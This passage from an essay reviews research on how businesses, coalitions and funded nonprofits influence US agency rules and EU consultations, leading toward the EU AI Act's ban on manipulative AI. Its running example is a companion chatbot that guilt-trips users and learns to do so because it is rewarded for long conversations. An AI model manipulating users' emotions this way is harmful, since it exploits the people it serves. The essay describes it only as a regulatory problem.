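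Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses, and government sources at more than twice the rate. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies write from experience while their associations make the legal case. An agency may therefore receive a well-documented industry position even though the average company's comment cites few sources.

Spangher and colleagues interpret their data as support for Wagner. In their collection, 63% of industry's claims concerned economic costs and benefits and 67% of law firms' claims concerned legal authority, both of which agencies have to address. Individuals spread their claims over many subjects. This is compatible with Tran and colleagues' findings, because a company can argue in terms that an agency must answer without citing much. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) likewise describes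 research in which organised interests submitted massive comments that seemed designed to fill the record for later lawsuits.

The AI study does not measure outcomes, since many of the proposals have not led to regulation. It shows what regulators received but not what persuaded them. Information capture through private knowledge or the threat of a lawsuit remains possible, but capture through the volume of cited research looks unlikely in these dockets.

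### Coalitions and mass campaigns

Commenters can also try to win through allies or numbers. Political scientist Maraam Dwidar studied coalitions of groups that signed comments together, and described the work in the Niskanen Center podcast *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* (2019). Her sample covered about 350 rules that some 90 agencies proposed between 2005 and 2015. She used plagiarism-detection software to find phrases that a coalition's comment shared with the final rule.

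Coalitions of different kinds of organisation, such as a company and a civil liberties group, had much more of their language in final rules. Coalitions that spanned both political parties, had business members or had more money did not do better. Dwidar thinks mixed coalitions produce better proposals, and that officials take unlikely partners seriously when they agree.

The software might have been picking up passages that commenters quoted from the draft. To check, Dwidar removed such quotations by hand from about 225 comments, one year's worth, and the new scores correlated with the old ones at about 0.92. This addresses the quotation problem, but a coalition and an agency could still have drawn on the same source.

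Dwidar's result does not necessarily contradict Yackee and Yackee's, because the two studies address different questions. Businesses rarely joined the coalitions that Dwidar studied and usually lobbied in other ways. A company or trade association could still have influence when it comments alone, even if a business member adds nothing to a coalition's influence. Coalitions were also more successful on rules that attracted less attention, which fits the suspicion that the businesses in Yackee and Yackee's study benefited when few people were paying attention.

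Mass campaigns, in which thousands of people send the same letter, rely on volume. Balla and colleagues studied 1,049 such campaigns on 22 EPA rules and found that the agency was more likely to refer to detailed comments than to form letters. They also found that changes in the rules matched the detailed comments more closely.

Devin Judge-Lord, in *Policy Influence*, objects that this compares an organisation's lawyers with its campaign staff. An environmental group sends a technical comment and organises letters to make officials take that comment seriously, so studies should test whether the whole coalition does better when it has a campaign. Judge-Lord identified coalitions by computer, then hand-coded whether each one got what it wanted in a random sample of rules.

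Campaigns still made little direct difference. Coalitions won more often when more members of Congress supported them, but those members disproportionately supported business-led coalitions, while public interest groups ran most of the campaigns. The result is hard to interpret because groups choose when to campaign. If public interest groups often campaign to recruit their own members, or when they expect to lose, a campaign could help them and still appear useless in the data.

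In the *Conclusion* to the same work, Judge-Lord argues that campaigns most probably have an indirect effect, by getting Congress involved. When the Federal Trade Commission proposed its "Do Not Call" rule against telemarketing, its staff feared that the industry's allies in Congress would block it. Thousands of people wrote in support. Officials told Judge-Lord that this "scared off" the opponents, and Congress wrote the agency's authority for the rule into law the following year.

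*Why Comment?* (Kinnard 2026) found that, in rules the SEC proposed between 2010 and 2022, the agency was no more responsive to committee chairs and majority-party members of Congress than to other members, and that it responded more to better comments. But Kinnard measured responsiveness by citations, which Love found to be a poor guide to changes in the text.

### What the studies show about definitions

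Almost none of this research separates changes to definitions from other changes. The closest evidence is *When Will They Listen?*, a Mercatus Center study by Stuart Shapiro of Rutgers University (not the Shapiro who wrote *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*). The study found that, for rules with a large economic impact, agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised. Requests only for clearer language succeeded more than half the time. Requests for substantive changes succeeded significantly less often, and agencies rarely changed policy in response to objections to a rule's legal basis.

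A company's lobbyist could take advantage of this by asking the agency to clarify that "manipulative techniques" means techniques that users cannot perceive. This sounds like a request for clearer language, but the new definition would exclude Ana's chatbot, whose appeals to guilt were easy to see. Shapiro's figures do not show how many successful clarifications were of this sort. Most clarifications were probably harmless, since drafts contain unclear sentences and companies have good reason to point them out.

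The newer methods are badly suited to finding such cases. DOCKET extracts provisions that require, permit or prohibit an action, and definitions often do none of these. When its model classifies changes to provisions, it can label one "definition_clarified", which the instructions list among changes that do not alter anyone's burden. The model could instead apply a label for looser scope, but only if it detects that the new definition covers less.

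Fan and Yao leave simple restatements of definitions out of their analysis. Their approach can also miss changes to an obligation's effect, because a definition can change what an obligation covers without changing its wording. If a rule says that no provider may use manipulative techniques, and the agency narrows "manipulative techniques" in another section, the obligation reads the same in the draft and the final rule. Software would record it as unchanged even if it now covered half as many products. It might also fail to connect the obligation with the comments that caused the change, since those comments discussed the definition.

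Dwidar's method would catch a definition that an agency copied word for word, and she argues that a few added words can have serious consequences. But her measure scores a coalition higher when it shares more language with the rule, so a long, unimportant passage counts for more than the single word "knowingly". Researchers who code by hand whether a rule became stricter or weaker could notice the effect of that word, but their results would combine it with the effects of every other change in the rule.

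A direct test would require people to read each version of a definition and decide which real products it covers. Fan and Yao's human check suggests that this is feasible. They separately judged whether the changes in 150 pairs of texts would alter what a regulated company had to do, and disagreed on only six pairs.

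## Influence outside the public record

A company that wants the word "knowingly" in a definition is better off getting it into the draft rule than asking for it in a public comment. American courts expect a final rule to stay close to the draft. An agency that makes a material change after the comment period may have to publish a new draft and take comments again, and a court can strike down the rule if the agency doesn't. Judges imposed this requirement to protect the public's right to comment, but it encourages officials to settle most of the text before they publish the draft.

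A published draft is probably easier to narrow than to widen. *Rulemaking in the Shade*, by Wagner, Barnes and Peters, cites William West's argument that cutting something from a draft carries less legal risk than adding to it, because nobody can say that a deletion caught them by surprise. Suppose a draft rule on companion apps defines manipulation as influence that users do not notice. If campaigners want it to cover guilt trips, like those of Ana's chatbot, companies could complain that they never had a chance to comment on the new obligation. Removing guilt trips from a draft that already covers them would be less risky for the agency, but a court did strike down an EPA monitoring rule in 2005 after the agency reversed its position between the draft and the final text.

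### Contacts before the draft

The best count of early contacts comes from Wagner and colleagues' study of the ninety EPA rules on toxic air emissions that Pierce discussed. They used each rule's docket index to record who had contacted the agency, when and how. Before it published a draft, the EPA logged an average of about 170 contacts per rule with industry, nine with state regulators and 0.7 with public interest groups. About half of the industry contacts were informal letters, calls and meetings, and the rest were correspondence that followed the agency's formal requests for information.

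The EPA did not have to log these contacts, so the true numbers are probably higher. Former employees suggested that staff did not choose which contacts to log based on their source. The agency spent about four years on the average draft and a year and a half turning it into a final rule.

Part of the imbalance comes from the task Congress set. For each industry, the EPA had to find the plants with the lowest emissions and work out what the others could achieve, and the companies held most of the data. The agency itself started more than a third of the informal written exchanges. But companies also volunteered draft regulations. One corporate official told the legal scholar Cary Coglianese about spending nine months on a 300-page draft, which the company gave to the EPA before the agency had really started its own work. An industry lawyer quoted in the study said supplying a draft appeals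 to companies because whatever the agency leaves in reflects their thinking.

The EPA issued 73% of these rules under court-ordered deadlines, and Wagner and colleagues expect that environmental groups brought most or all of the lawsuits behind those orders. Suing was a sensible use of a small budget, because large plants' toxic emissions had gone effectively unregulated until 1990 and almost any rule was an improvement. But the lawsuits may also have weakened the rules, because an agency in a hurry depends more on the companies that can answer its questions quickly.

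These counts measure access rather than influence, since there was no earlier text to compare with the draft. Wagner and colleagues argue that companies would be unlikely to make this much effort if it had no effect. They also point out that environmental groups won five of the six challenges to these rules that courts decided, and that some of the rulings sharply criticised the EPA for protecting the public too little. This is better evidence that the rules favoured industry, though six cases out of ninety are unlikely to be typical, since groups with little money would take only their strongest cases to court.

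Yackee, in *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying* (2012), examined whether private contacts with officials were linked to regulatory outcomes. The study covers 19 rules at seven US transport agencies. Each rule began with an advance notice, an optional step in which the agency asks the public questions before drafting a rule. Yackee's team sampled people and organisations that had answered those notices and interviewed 133 of them by telephone. About 40% said they had also communicated privately with officials about the rule, usually face to face. The team then judged whether each agency had moved towards more or less regulation by the time it published a draft or dropped the idea, and whether each respondent had wanted that change.

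Respondents with private contact had an 82% chance of getting the shift they wanted, compared with 58% for those without it. The gap remained when Yackee controlled for the rule's importance and complexity, and for whether the respondent had also worked through Congress or the courts.

The estimate is indirect because Yackee scored the direction of the whole rule. If the agency regulated less, everyone who wanted less regulation counts as successful, including those who never talked to officials. The result therefore means that people who talked to officials more often got the direction they wanted. Talking may have influenced the rule, or officials may have preferred to talk to people they already agreed with.

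On this evidence, private contact mattered more for stopping rules than for shaping them. It was associated with a 41-point higher chance of the desired outcome on rules that agencies withdrew, compared with 18 points on rules they completed. Only 41 respondents commented on the withdrawn rules, and Yackee calls the comparison suggestive. If the pattern is real, research that compares comments with final rules misses some of the most complete lobbying victories, because an agency that drops a ban leaves no definition to study.

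Business made only 31% of the private contacts in the transport study. Government bodies, mostly state transport departments, made 39% and rated their own influence highest, while businesses rated theirs lowest. These results don't fit the EPA figures well, perhaps because transport rules attract a wider range of people, especially when an advance notice invites them in. The two studies also used different counting methods. Yackee recorded whether a respondent had any private contact, so a carmaker that met officials ten times would count once, whereas Wagner and colleagues would have counted ten contacts.

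### Changes after the comment period

Once an agency has dealt with the comments, it sends significant rules to OIRA, a White House office, for a final review. Outsiders can ask OIRA for a meeting during that review. Since 1993, a presidential order has required officials to log these meetings and publish any documents visitors hand over, so the public can find out who came but little of what they said.

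Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, compared the text that agencies sent to OIRA with the text they later published. Of the 1,526 final rules that OIRA reviewed between January 2005 and June 2011, outside groups lobbied on only 126. Among the lobbied rules that they could analyse, an average of 18% of the text changed during review, and the median was 11%. Each additional group that lobbied was associated with 0.6 percentage points more change, and each professional lobbying firm with about two points more.

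Haeder and Yackee describe two rules that changed after lobbying. Drug companies lobbied on a rule that withdrew permission for certain inhalers containing ozone-depleting substances, and one document included a request for more time for a widely used asthma drug. The published rule gave that drug an extra year. A union of administrative law judges lobbied on a rule that would have let the Social Security Administration take over scheduling their hearings. The final rule reduced this to a three-year pilot and dropped a minimum number of cases that judges had to process each year. Haeder and Yackee treat both cases as suggestive, since officials could have made these changes for other reasons.

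Haeder and Yackee's finding about meetings with only one side present attracted the most attention. Each industry-only meeting was associated with 2.3 points more change to the text. The estimate for meetings with public interest groups alone was about twice as large, at five points, but it was very uncertain, probably because such meetings were rare, and was not statistically significant. *New Research Affirms That Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway*, a post by the Center for Progressive Reform, an American advocacy group, took the lack of a significant effect to mean that public interest groups gain nothing from lobbying unopposed. The data cannot show this, or that OIRA listens more to an industry lobbyist than to a campaigner. The Center's own 2011 count is more informative on this point. It found that 65% of the people who attended OIRA meetings represented regulated industry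 and 12% represented public interest groups.

Haeder and Yackee did not measure whether the changes made rules stricter or weaker. Their software, like the software that compares comments with rules, would give little weight to one added word such as "knowingly". Their results held when they weighted each change for importance on a scale from one to three, but a one-word change would count for almost nothing even at the highest weight.

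A rule's wording can change after the final version is published. The EPA revised about 70% of its air-toxics rules, on average about five times each, and took public comments on fewer than half of those revisions. Wagner and colleagues could not establish what prompted most of the revisions, and many were probably technical corrections. Some revisions result from lawsuits, which the agency and the challengers can settle in private. Coglianese described an EPA rule on wood preserving. 267 individuals and groups commented on it, but only three of them took part in the court case. Greenpeace and the Environmental Defense Fund had won concessions during the comment period but did not join the litigation, in which the parties reversed some of those concessions.

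### Groups that companies fund

A company can also influence the public record without appearing in it, by funding an organisation that comments. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) matched comments on US federal rules from 2003 to 2016 with the tax records of charitable foundations linked to the country's largest companies. In the year after a non-profit received a grant, it was 76% more likely to comment on a rule that its donor had also commented on. The study compared the same company and non-profit at different times, so a lasting interest in the same subjects cannot explain the increase.

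Non-profits' comments also resembled their donors' comments more than other non-profits' comments did, especially just after a grant. When a company's recent grantee had commented, the agency's published discussion of the final rule was closer to the company's own comment, and the agency was more likely to cite the company. But Love found that agencies often cite comments they go on to reject, and Bertrand and colleagues claim only that the company gets more attention, at the very least.

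Non-profits that echo a corporate donor's comments may have changed what they say in return for money, or the company may have funded groups that already agreed with it and could not otherwise afford to comment. The timing of the grants makes the second explanation harder to believe, because a company would have to spot a like-minded group just as a relevant rule came up, but it remains possible. Either way, an official who doesn't know about the grant may mistake one interest for two. Dwidar found that agencies borrow more from coalitions of unlikely partners, which suggests why a company might pay for a partner that looks independent.

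Some of the cases Bertrand and colleagues collected concern how a harm is described. After Coca-Cola's foundation gave $1 million to an association of children's dentists, the association stopped calling soft drinks a significant factor in tooth decay and called the evidence unclear. A similar shift could matter a great deal for a ban that requires significant harm. If a mental health charity with a grant from a chatbot company told an agency that the evidence on companion apps was unclear, officials would probably give the statement more weight than if the company had made it.

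*Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (2020) estimates that 6.3% of corporate charitable giving in the United States may be politically motivated, a sum equal to about a third of what companies and other groups spend on federal lobbying. Most of this giving probably has nothing to do with comments on proposed rules, since the estimate is based on how closely the giving follows companies' campaign donations.

### What is known about AI companies

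Research on AI companies' private influence is newer and relies on weaker methods. For *How Do AI Companies Fine-Tune Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about how industry could capture American policy on general-purpose AI. They identified channels including agenda-setting, advocacy, ties with academics and control over information.

Agenda-setting, advocacy, academic funding and control over information could all affect a definition before anyone drafts it. Agenda-setting influences which problems lawmakers have in mind. Lawmakers who have spent a year hearing about faked videos of politicians may define manipulation as deception, which would leave out a chatbot that makes people feel guilty without lying to them. Advocacy includes the ordinary work of asking for particular words. Companies that fund academic research may influence which harms researchers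 study, and so which harms officials can cite evidence for. Companies also control information that regulators may lack, such as how many users stay up late talking to a chatbot.

Interviews can help identify channels of influence but are a poor way to measure how much each one matters. Seventeen people cannot represent everyone who works on AI policy, and experts in a small field read the same articles and talk to each other, so their agreement may come from a shared source. They also probably know more about open campaigns than about private meetings they did not attend. An expert can say that a company lobbied against a definition but will rarely know whether the lobbying changed it.

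*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) identifies 27 patterns in how companies influence policy, based on news articles published around large international AI events. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* compares these patterns to the methods of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. The list is much fuller than the one from the interviews. But journalists can report only the influence that somebody has noticed, and coverage of summits may not show how companies influence policy at other times.

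*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) studies agenda-setting in Congress. It analyses six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony, to identify the ideas about AI that dominated them. Because the analysis set out to find industry-friendly ideas about technology and the public interest, it is better at describing those ideas than at showing that they outweighed others. The hearings were also public, so they show which ideas reached the senators but not what companies told the senators' staff beforehand.

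None of this measures an effect on a rule's wording, whereas the studies of older US rules at least try to. Tran and colleagues' doubts about capture through public comments are compatible with either heavy or very little influence through private channels. They do mention research by Yew and Judge on one way private expertise could replace a ban altogether: technical claims about AI safety can steer oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI companies.

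### The case for private contact

Officials often cannot write a workable rule without talking to the companies it will bind, and an early private conversation may be the best way to do so. An EPA official told Coglianese that the alternative was to consult textbooks and write ridiculous rules about things the agency didn't understand. In Yackee's survey, respondents with private contacts were 52% more likely than others to have given officials data or scientific studies. Private talks also let officials ask follow-up questions and let companies admit, without competitors or shareholders hearing, that a requirement would be cheap to meet. Yackee therefore thinks that some privacy may be desirable before the draft, when people are still exploring options, as long as the public can comment afterwards. In 2011 President Obama asked agencies to seek the views of those affected before publishing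 a draft.

The argument is, if anything, stronger for AI. An agency that wants to stop chatbots from making people feel guilty needs to know how companies reward their models in training, whether engineers can detect guilt trips automatically, and what a model is likely to do instead once guilt trips are trained out. Without that knowledge, the agency could easily ban a phrase and leave the behaviour untouched. A company's engineers can also point out harmless products that a draft would forbid by accident, such as an app that helps someone quit smoking by bringing up their daughter's wedding.

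*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance about AI turn to those with expertise, and that the dominant technology companies supplying it have a stake in the answer. A company can benefit without lying. Wagner and colleagues quote a 1978 book on regulatory strategy that advises companies to offer selected facts, and to bury any damaging document they cannot withhold in a mass of irrelevant material. The chatbot company would gladly tell the agency about the smoking app, but it has no reason to mention that its own product would escape the narrower definition it proposes.

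Officials' need for information justifies talking to companies, but not talking almost only to them, as the EPA did before it drafted its air-toxics rules. Officials can check much of what a company tells them with a competitor, a former employee or an independent researcher, if they know whom to ask and have the time. They could also ask a campaign group to read a company's suggested definition and name the products it would leave out.

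People who give officials information tend to suggest wording too, though. In Yackee's survey, respondents with private contacts were also 62% more likely than others to have offered officials language for the rule. A company's engineer may give officials a true and useful explanation of how a chatbot rewarded for long conversations learns to make people feel guilty. In the same meeting, the company's lawyer can suggest that the rule cover only chatbots "designed" to do so.

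## What studies of EU lobbying and consultations show

The European Commission has tried for more than twenty years to avoid hearing only from industry, whereas the EPA heard mostly from industry before it drafted its air-toxics rules. In a 2001 white paper, the Commission promised to reduce the risk of policymakers "just listening to one side of the argument", and it set minimum standards for consultations a year later. It also funds non-governmental organisations (NGOs), partly to balance business. Researchers have since found that business takes part in EU consultations far more than campaigners do. Separate studies have found that business often gets less of what it wants in the resulting laws than campaigners do.

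### Who takes part

*Determinants of Upper-Class Dominance in the Heavenly Chorus* (Rasmussen and Carroll, 2014) examined 220 online consultations that the Commission held between 2001 and 2010. *Countering Bias?* (Binderkrantz, Blom-Hansen and Senninger, 2019) reports that the study found business dominated these consultations even more than it dominates the EU's register of interest groups. The register is an imperfect baseline because nobody knows how much it already over-represents business.

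Binderkrantz and colleagues compared who takes part in different types of Commission consultation. They read the impact assessments for 368 major initiatives from 2011 to 2016, reports in which officials must describe whom they consulted. Nearly three quarters of the initiatives included an online consultation open to everyone. Business took part in 90% of these open consultations and NGOs in 66%. In meetings between officials and selected outsiders, business took part in 61% and NGOs in 34%. NGOs were present about three quarters as often as business when anyone could reply, and just over half as often when officials chose whom to meet. Trade unions took part in only a fifth of the open consultations.

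How often the Commission consulted business and NGOs also depended on the subject. When an initiative regulated a specific industry, the Commission consulted business in 97% of cases and NGOs in 61%. On general regulation, which includes consumer protection and policing, it consulted business in 76% of cases and NGOs in 74%.

These figures suggest that the Commission can attract a wider mix of participants by opening a consultation to everyone, but they are weaker evidence that this corrects the imbalance. The coders recorded only whether each type of participant took part, so a consultation with 300 companies and two NGOs counts the same as one with equal numbers. Business can therefore supply most of the replies, as Rasmussen and Carroll found, even when NGOs take part in most consultations. The Commission may also choose the open format for subjects that already interest NGOs. Except for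 trade unions, the link between open consultations and wider participation remained after controlling for the type of policy, but Binderkrantz and colleagues say they cannot determine its cause from their data.

Business may also dominate a forum without receiving special treatment. Rasmussen and Gross, in *Biased Access?*, linked the EU register to the membership of the Commission's advisory committees. Business groups held most of the places, but the selection process did not generally favour them over other groups. The imbalance seems to start earlier, with who organises and registers in Brussels, in which case even fair officials would hear mostly from business.

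Røed and Hansen (2018) studied 350 online consultations and found that participation was more lopsided on complex proposals and less lopsided on prominent ones. A ban on manipulative AI is both complex and prominent. The ban itself attracts attention, but few organisations have the resources to follow the technical debate over what "appreciably impairing" means.

### Who gets what they want

Lobbying success in the EU is usually explained as an exchange in which interest groups give officials and politicians the information they need in return for influence. Klüver (2012), in *Die Macht der Informationen* ("The Power of Information"), points out that the Commission employs far fewer people than the city of Rotterdam. A member of the European Parliament typically has only two policy advisers, a secretary and an intern to help with many complex bills, so anyone who can explain a bill to them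 has a chance to shape it.

Klüver's main contribution was to shift attention from individual lobbyists to lobbying coalitions, meaning everyone who wants the same outcome on an issue, whether or not they have ever spoken to each other. This definition is looser than the one in Dwidar's American study, where coalition members signed comments together. Under Klüver's definition, a small chatbot company that cannot afford a lobbyist would still benefit if large technology firms, advertisers and a few academics were sending officials arguments for the narrow definition of prohibited harm that it wanted.

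Klüver analysed 2,696 interest groups and 56 policy initiatives using Wordfish, software that places texts along a line according to how often they use particular words. Each group's consultation reply, the Commission's initial position and the outcome were placed on this line, and a group counted as successful if policy moved towards its position. In *Lobbying in the European Union* (2013), Klüver reports that success depended on how much information, citizen support and economic power the whole coalition supplied. *Lobbying as a collective enterprise* (2013), which combines the text analysis with an online survey of interest groups, reaches the same conclusion after controlling for the characteristics of individual groups and issues.

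Voltolini (2013), reviewing the book, noted that it covers only groups that answered consultations and so misses those that lobby in other ways. Voltolini also questioned whether the three resources are separate, since a group can present public support or economic weight to officials as information. Wordfish, like the software in the American studies, would barely register a single added word such as "purposefully".

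In *Interest group success in the European Union*, Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015) relied on officials' judgement instead of word counts. They sampled 70 Commission proposals from 2008 to 2010 and held 95 interviews with the officials responsible. Each official named up to three disputed issues in a proposal and placed the interest groups, the EU institutions and the final law on a scale from 0 to 100. The official also marked the reversion point, where policy would have ended up if the law had failed. The dataset covers 112 issues and 1,043 lobbying positions, 651 of them from business. As a check, coders read consultation replies for 251 of the positions and largely agreed with the officials.

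The measure of success is a group's distance from the reversion point minus its distance from the outcome:

$$s = |x - RP| - |x - O|$$

Here $x$ is what the group wanted, $RP$ is the reversion point (what would have happened without a law) and $O$ is the outcome. One dispute was over car tyre noise. Tyre and car manufacturers wanted no new limits, which was also the reversion point, so $x$ and $RP$ were both 0 for them. Environmental groups wanted the strictest limit, at 100. The final law was three quarters of the way to the environmental groups' position, at 75. The environmental groups therefore scored 100 − 25 = 75, and the manufacturers scored 0 − 75 = −75.

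Across all the issues, citizen groups, which campaign for causes unrelated to their members' jobs, scored 25 on average and business scored −2. If a shift of more than five points counts as a win or a loss, 65% of citizen groups won and 12% lost, while 39% of business actors won and 44% lost. The gap in average scores was still about 20 points after Dür and colleagues controlled for media attention, technical knowledge, the number of groups on the same side and the distance from the Commission's position. It also held for both individual companies and trade associations, whether or not businesses agreed with each other on an issue.

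Business usually lost because it was defending the status quo. Once the EU had built most of its single market, the Commission turned to laws protecting consumers, workers and the environment. Business generally opposed these laws, while the Commission and Parliament were allies of citizen groups. In *Contrary to popular opinion, business actors are less successful than citizen groups* (2015), a shorter account of the study, Dür and colleagues describe much business lobbying as an attempt to limit a loss that is already coming.

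Their results only partly match Klüver's. Having more groups on one's side brought no advantage, and if anything a slight disadvantage. But the number of groups is a poor measure of how much information they supply, and in some of the models groups with more technical knowledge did better. The studies disagree more sharply about whether the type of group matters. Dür and colleagues report that Klüver, like Christine Mahoney in an earlier study, found no difference between types.

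### Why European and American results differ

The finding that business often loses seems to contradict Yackee and Yackee, who found that business commenters moved American rules and others did not. Much of the contradiction may come from researchers' different baselines. American studies usually measure influence against an agency's published draft, because commenters respond to that draft. Dür and colleagues measure it against what would have happened with no law.

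Their data show how much this matters. On their scale, where higher numbers mean more regulation, the median reversion point was 0, the median business position 27, the median outcome 50, the Commission's median position 70 and the citizen groups' median position 100. If these five medians described a single law, the same outcome could be counted as a win for either business or citizen groups. This is a simplification, because each median comes from a different mix of issues.

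| Way of measuring success | Business (wanted 27) | Citizen groups (wanted 100) | Who does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the outcome (smaller is better) | 23 | 50 | Business |
| Gain compared with no law | +4 | +50 | Citizen groups |
| Gain compared with the Commission's proposal | +20 | −20 | Business |

Campaigners gained far more than business from having a law, but business got a weaker one than the Commission had proposed.

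Whether the American evidence shows a victory for industry also depends on the comparison. After receiving comments, the EPA changed its air-toxics rules, and most of the changes weakened them. But environmental groups still gained from almost all of the rules compared with having none.

For a prohibited practice, measuring gains against having no law can be badly misleading. The EU had no general ban on manipulative AI before the AI Act, so any ban counts as a loss for a company that wanted none. If lobbying left the ban with little effect, the outcome should sit close to 0 on the scale, but an official who mainly remembered that the ban had survived might still place it at 80. The officials also named fewer than two disputed issues per proposal on average, so the data would probably not have included a fight over one condition in a ban.

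The EU and the United States also differ in how easily a proposal becomes law. Passing legislation extends the Commission's powers and reputation, so it tends to propose what it expects Parliament and the national governments to accept. Of 125 proposals from 2008, the EU had completed 108 by the time of the study, and only eight had lapsed or been withdrawn. Dür and colleagues contrast this with the United States, where existing policy usually survives political struggles. A company that opposes any change therefore has a better chance in Washington than in Brussels, where it has to concentrate on the details of the proposal.

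This reasoning depends on the Commission proposing stricter rules. If it proposes to relax an existing law, as in much of the Digital Omnibus on AI, companies become its allies and campaigners defend the status quo. The theory then predicts that business will do better than it did between 2008 and 2010.

Public attention explains some of the remaining difference. Most of the rules in Yackee and Yackee's sample drew little attention, whereas Dür and colleagues, with six exceptions, chose only proposals that at least two of five newspapers had mentioned. In the European sample, business on average gained about 10 points on issues with little conflict between interest groups and lost about 9 where conflict was high. On the 39 issues that no citizen group lobbied on, business gained about 8.

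Business also gained an average of 24 points, against 14 for citizen groups, on issues where Parliament had a limited role. On issues where Parliament was a full co-legislator, business lost about 3 points and citizen groups gained 31. After Dür and colleagues added controls, the two types of group did about equally well when conflict was low or Parliament's role was limited. The European evidence therefore supports the view that business loses its disadvantage in quiet settings, but not that it reliably wins there.

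American research on lobbying in general has had similar findings. *Assessing Business Advantage in Washington Lobbying* (2015) found that business was less likely than citizen interests to achieve its goals when it faced opposition. In the rare cases without opposition, it was much more likely to succeed than other unopposed advocates. Findings from the EU and the US appear to differ less when researchers compare only contested issues.

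The European result may understate business success because the study begins when the Commission publishes a proposal, so it misses ideas that companies had already persuaded officials to drop. Marshall, Dür and Bernhagen list this among the objections to their finding in *From REACH to the Regulation of Financial Services*. They partly answer it by noting that business opposed many of the proposals outright, which would be odd if it had controlled the agenda. That shows business did not control everything, but not how many stricter proposals never appeared. Their later book, *The Political Influence of Business in the European Union*, adds three case studies and concludes that business is no more influential than other interests in shaping contemporary EU policies.

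A group can also get the outcome it wanted without having influenced it. Dür and colleagues accept that bargaining between the EU institutions could have produced the same laws without any lobbying. Citizen groups may have won largely because Parliament already agreed with them, in which case their score reflects the politics of the time more than their campaigns.

### What companies told the Commission about AI

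The Commission consulted on AI regulation from February to June 2020, the year before it proposed the AI Act. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) used the replies to measure what different groups wanted. Of 1,216 replies, the study excluded 460 that did not identify the respondent, 119 from outside the EU and 132 from private citizens. Of the remaining 505, 201 (40%) came from companies and business associations, 109 from NGOs, 85 from academic institutions and 110 from others such as trade unions and public authorities. About a quarter of the business replies came from technology firms and their associations.

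Business was the largest group but not a majority, which fits the finding that participation is more balanced on prominent subjects. The comparison is rough, though, because more than a third of the replies were unidentified.

The questionnaire asked respondents to rate statements from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (very important). Tallberg and colleagues measured concern about AI by averaging the answers to six questions about its risks, which covered safety, fundamental rights, discrimination, unexplainable actions, compensation for harm and inaccuracy. They measured how strict respondents thought the rules should be by averaging six more, on training data, record-keeping, information about a system's purpose, accuracy, human oversight, and liability and safety rules.

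| Group | Concern about AI | Support for strict rules |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic institutions | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGOs | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses were clearly less worried and less keen on strict rules, but on average they rated mandatory requirements as important. The gap in concern between businesses and academic institutions was largest for unexplainable actions, inaccuracy and compensation, at about 0.6 points, and was only 0.24 for safety. Among the proposed requirements, the gap was largest for human oversight, at 0.55 points, and smallest for information about a system's purpose.

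Technology firms were about 0.4 points less concerned than other businesses, although that difference was only weakly significant, and they wanted similarly strict rules. The gap between business and everyone else was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors. From the weakest sector to the strongest, the predicted business score fell from about 4.1 to 3.8 for concern and from 4.4 to 4.1 for strict rules. Tallberg and colleagues treat both results as support for their theory, but only the pattern for concern was statistically significant in their main model.

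The scale probably hides some of the disagreement. Most groups outside business scored close to 5 on strictness, so an NGO that wanted far more than the questionnaire offered had no way to show it. The written answers differed more in tone. An association of computer and communications companies warned that strict liability would have a "chilling effect on innovation", while a migrants' rights organisation wanted outside bodies, not the companies, to check compliance.

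The larger limitation for defining prohibited harm is that none of the twelve questions concerned a ban. A company could sincerely support human oversight, good training data and clear liability, score close to 5, and later ask for a ban on manipulation to cover only deliberate and hidden techniques. One of the few references to a prohibition that Tallberg and colleagues quote came from a trade union body that wanted to forbid software that makes decisions about workers unless the software can explain them. The study measures what groups said they wanted in 2020 and does not compare their answers with the AI Act.

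### When participation is a poor guide to influence

The European studies give several reasons to doubt that heavy business participation shows how much business shaped a law. This applies to the number of companies that reply to a consultation and to the counts of lobby meetings in campaign groups' reports on the AI Act, both of which people often treat as evidence of influence. Companies lobby hardest when a law threatens them, so heavy participation may mean they are losing. Business supplied 62% of the lobbying positions in the study of 70 proposals and still did worse than citizen groups on average.

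Counting participants also gives repeated arguments as much weight as new information. Ten companies and their trade association may send officials the same argument eleven times, while one engineer who can explain how a chatbot learns to make people feel guilty may tell them something they did not know. On Klüver's account, the engineer's contribution should matter more to the coalition's success.

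Bunea and Thomson (2015), in *Consultations with interest groups and the empowerment of executives*, examined 151 controversial issues in 54 legislative proposals. The final laws were closer to the Commission's proposals when it had first held open consultations with large numbers of interest groups. A large, open consultation may therefore help the Commission defend its proposal against Parliament and the national governments, whatever most respondents asked for.

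Low participation is also poor evidence that business had little influence. A company that talks to a ministry in its home country may see no reason to fill in the Commission's questionnaire, and would then be missing from both Klüver's data and the AI study.

The inference is safer when participation is one-sided, the subject is technical and Parliament has little say, because business then faces few opponents and the disadvantage that Dür and colleagues found largely disappears. Guidelines on the meaning of a ban fit these conditions better than the ban itself, because the Commission writes them and Parliament does not vote on their wording. Dür and colleagues studied legislation, so applying their findings to guidelines is an extrapolation. Still, in the Commission's 2024 consultation on its Article 5 guidelines, it would be more useful to know whether anyone opposed a company's preferred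 reading of "significant harm" than how many companies replied.

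## How the EU's ban on manipulative AI changed between 2021 and 2024

In April 2021, a European Commission draft of the AI Act leaked, containing a broad ban on manipulative AI. The official proposal, which the Commission released shortly afterwards, contained a much narrower ban. Over the next three years, Parliament and the Council widened that ban but also added conditions that make it harder to apply.

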